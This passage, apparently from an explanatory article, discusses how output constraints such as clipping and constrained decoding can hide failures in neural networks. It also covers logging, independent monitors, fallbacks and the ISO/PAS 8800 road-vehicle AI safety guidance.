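An enforcement layer can also make a serious failure harder to notice. Suppose a faulty sensor causes a glucose network to output −900 mg/dL, which is obviously wrong. Clipping changes this to 40, which a real patient could have. Clipping would also change an output of 5,000 to 400, and the pump may respond with a large dose of insulin.

Language models can also have built-in constraints. Software often needs their answers in a fixed format, such as a calendar entry with separate fields for the date and the duration. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and *constrained decoding* enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it.

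In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small language models on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one version, the prompt merely asked for the format. In the other, constrained decoding enforced it:

| Result | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 38.5% | 0% |
| Valid format, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

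The share of usable answers barely changed. Enforcement mainly replaced answers that software would have rejected with wrong answers that it would accept.

Enforcing the format can also cause new errors. In a separate test, Ray asked one of the models to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format with or without constrained decoding, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48% when constrained decoding enforced the format. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting entered as 180 minutes. Letting the model answer freely and formatting the result afterwards kept accuracy at 91.5%.

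*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found a more favourable effect. Across five small models and 14 tasks, enforcing the constraints made every answer valid and generally improved the content. The smallest Llama model's content score rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.99. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Ray's results. Many of Chavan's tasks involved copying information from a text or filling in fields, whereas many of Ray's required the model to work something out first.

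Some of Chavan's high scores were also misleading. One task asked for a web search followed by an email. A model produced both commands with every required field and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Another model left out the email, and its answer was still valid because the format required only one command.

Larger models also make errors that a format check can't catch. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract information from documents into a given format. GPT-5.4 followed the format in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its individual values matched the reference answers. The scoring somewhat overstates the errors, because it counted "United States" as wrong when the reference was "American". Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own model was tested, though it didn't come first.

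*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes constrained generation as controlling "form but not content". A numerical range is less superficial than a format because it excludes some wrong values. But for either constraint, a count of zero violations doesn't measure how many permitted answers are wrong.

### Requirements that no output limit can express

Some of the most important requirements can't be written as limits on a network's output. To enforce "detect every pedestrian", a layer would need the location of every pedestrian in each image, which is what the engineers are building the detector to find.

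A detector can satisfy every rule about labels and still miss a pedestrian. The 243 rules in *ROAD-R* apply to the labels of each box that the detector draws. A missed pedestrian has no box, so the detector breaks no rule by missing one, even if it draws no boxes at all.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Giunchiglia and colleagues report that the car neither braked nor steered away. The pedestrian was outside a designated crossing area, so a detector built to obey the rejected rule about crossings could not have described the scene correctly.

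Engineers can enforce a related requirement that doesn't depend on recognising a person. For example, they could require the car to slow down for any object its radar detects in the lane, however the camera's network classifies it. This rule depends on the radar, which can also miss objects. Engineers can also set a statistical target, such as missing at most one pedestrian in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting that target with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent test cases without a miss.

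### Logs, monitors and fallbacks

To stop a layer from hiding failures, engineers can record each raw output and how far the layer moved it. Suppose the layer moves one prediction in 1,000 during testing and one in 20 in use. For a glucose predictor that runs every five minutes, moved predictions would rise from about one every three and a half days to 14 a day, which would be obvious within a day. Ray similarly recommends reporting valid formats and correct answers separately.

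The log would not have flagged the prediction of 180 for a patient at 55, because no limit activated. Engineers can detect such errors by comparing each forecast with the reading that arrives later. The comparison comes too late to correct that forecast, but it can show that the network is getting worse. If it shows that the layer often changes raw predictions that were right, the limit probably needs correcting.

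To stop a bad prediction from causing harm, the system needs a monitor that doesn't fail along with the network. A second program that reads the same faulty glucose sensor may make the same mistake, whereas a finger-prick test provides independent evidence. Another type of monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how SMIRK, an automotive system, combines such a monitor with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But this type of monitor may miss a bad prediction made from ordinary-looking inputs.

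The system also needs a fallback for when a monitor raises an alarm or no output can meet all the limits. An insulin pump, for example, could stop delivery and alert the patient. Stopping protects against low glucose, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long, so the fallback needs a time limit and a plan for what to do when it expires.

Giunchiglia and colleagues propose writing the rules before collecting data and reviewing them at every later stage. When a model behaves unexpectedly, the team first checks whether the rule is right, then whether the data are representative. If the model breaks a rule in testing, the team either revises the rule or has another part of the system handle it. The team also has to resolve conflicts between rules during these reviews, preferably before an enforcement layer receives an input for which no output satisfies all the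 rules.

### What a safety standard asks for

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. This guidance does not prescribe a particular network structure, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed product requirements. Instead, developers have to build an *assurance argument* for each project, which sets out why the AI parts of the vehicle are safe enough and what evidence supports this.

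A proof that a network always obeys its limits could be part of that evidence, but would cover only part of the argument. The guidance also addresses the risk from what ISO calls "output insufficiencies", which would presumably include a permitted but wrong prediction. The guidance has separate sections on deriving safety requirements, checking datasets, testing the AI component and analysing the safety of the whole AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), testing covers the model and the processing steps before and after it, separately and together. For a network with clipped outputs, this would mean testing the raw predictions as well as the clipped ones.

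Once the vehicle is on the road, the guidance also covers collecting data from use, periodically reviewing the assurance argument, and revalidating and reapproving the system after retraining. Retraining leaves a built-in constraint in place but may make the network less accurate within the limits, so a constrained network needs these checks too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes systems in which monitoring data can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change. A sudden rise in how often a limit activates would be a natural trigger.
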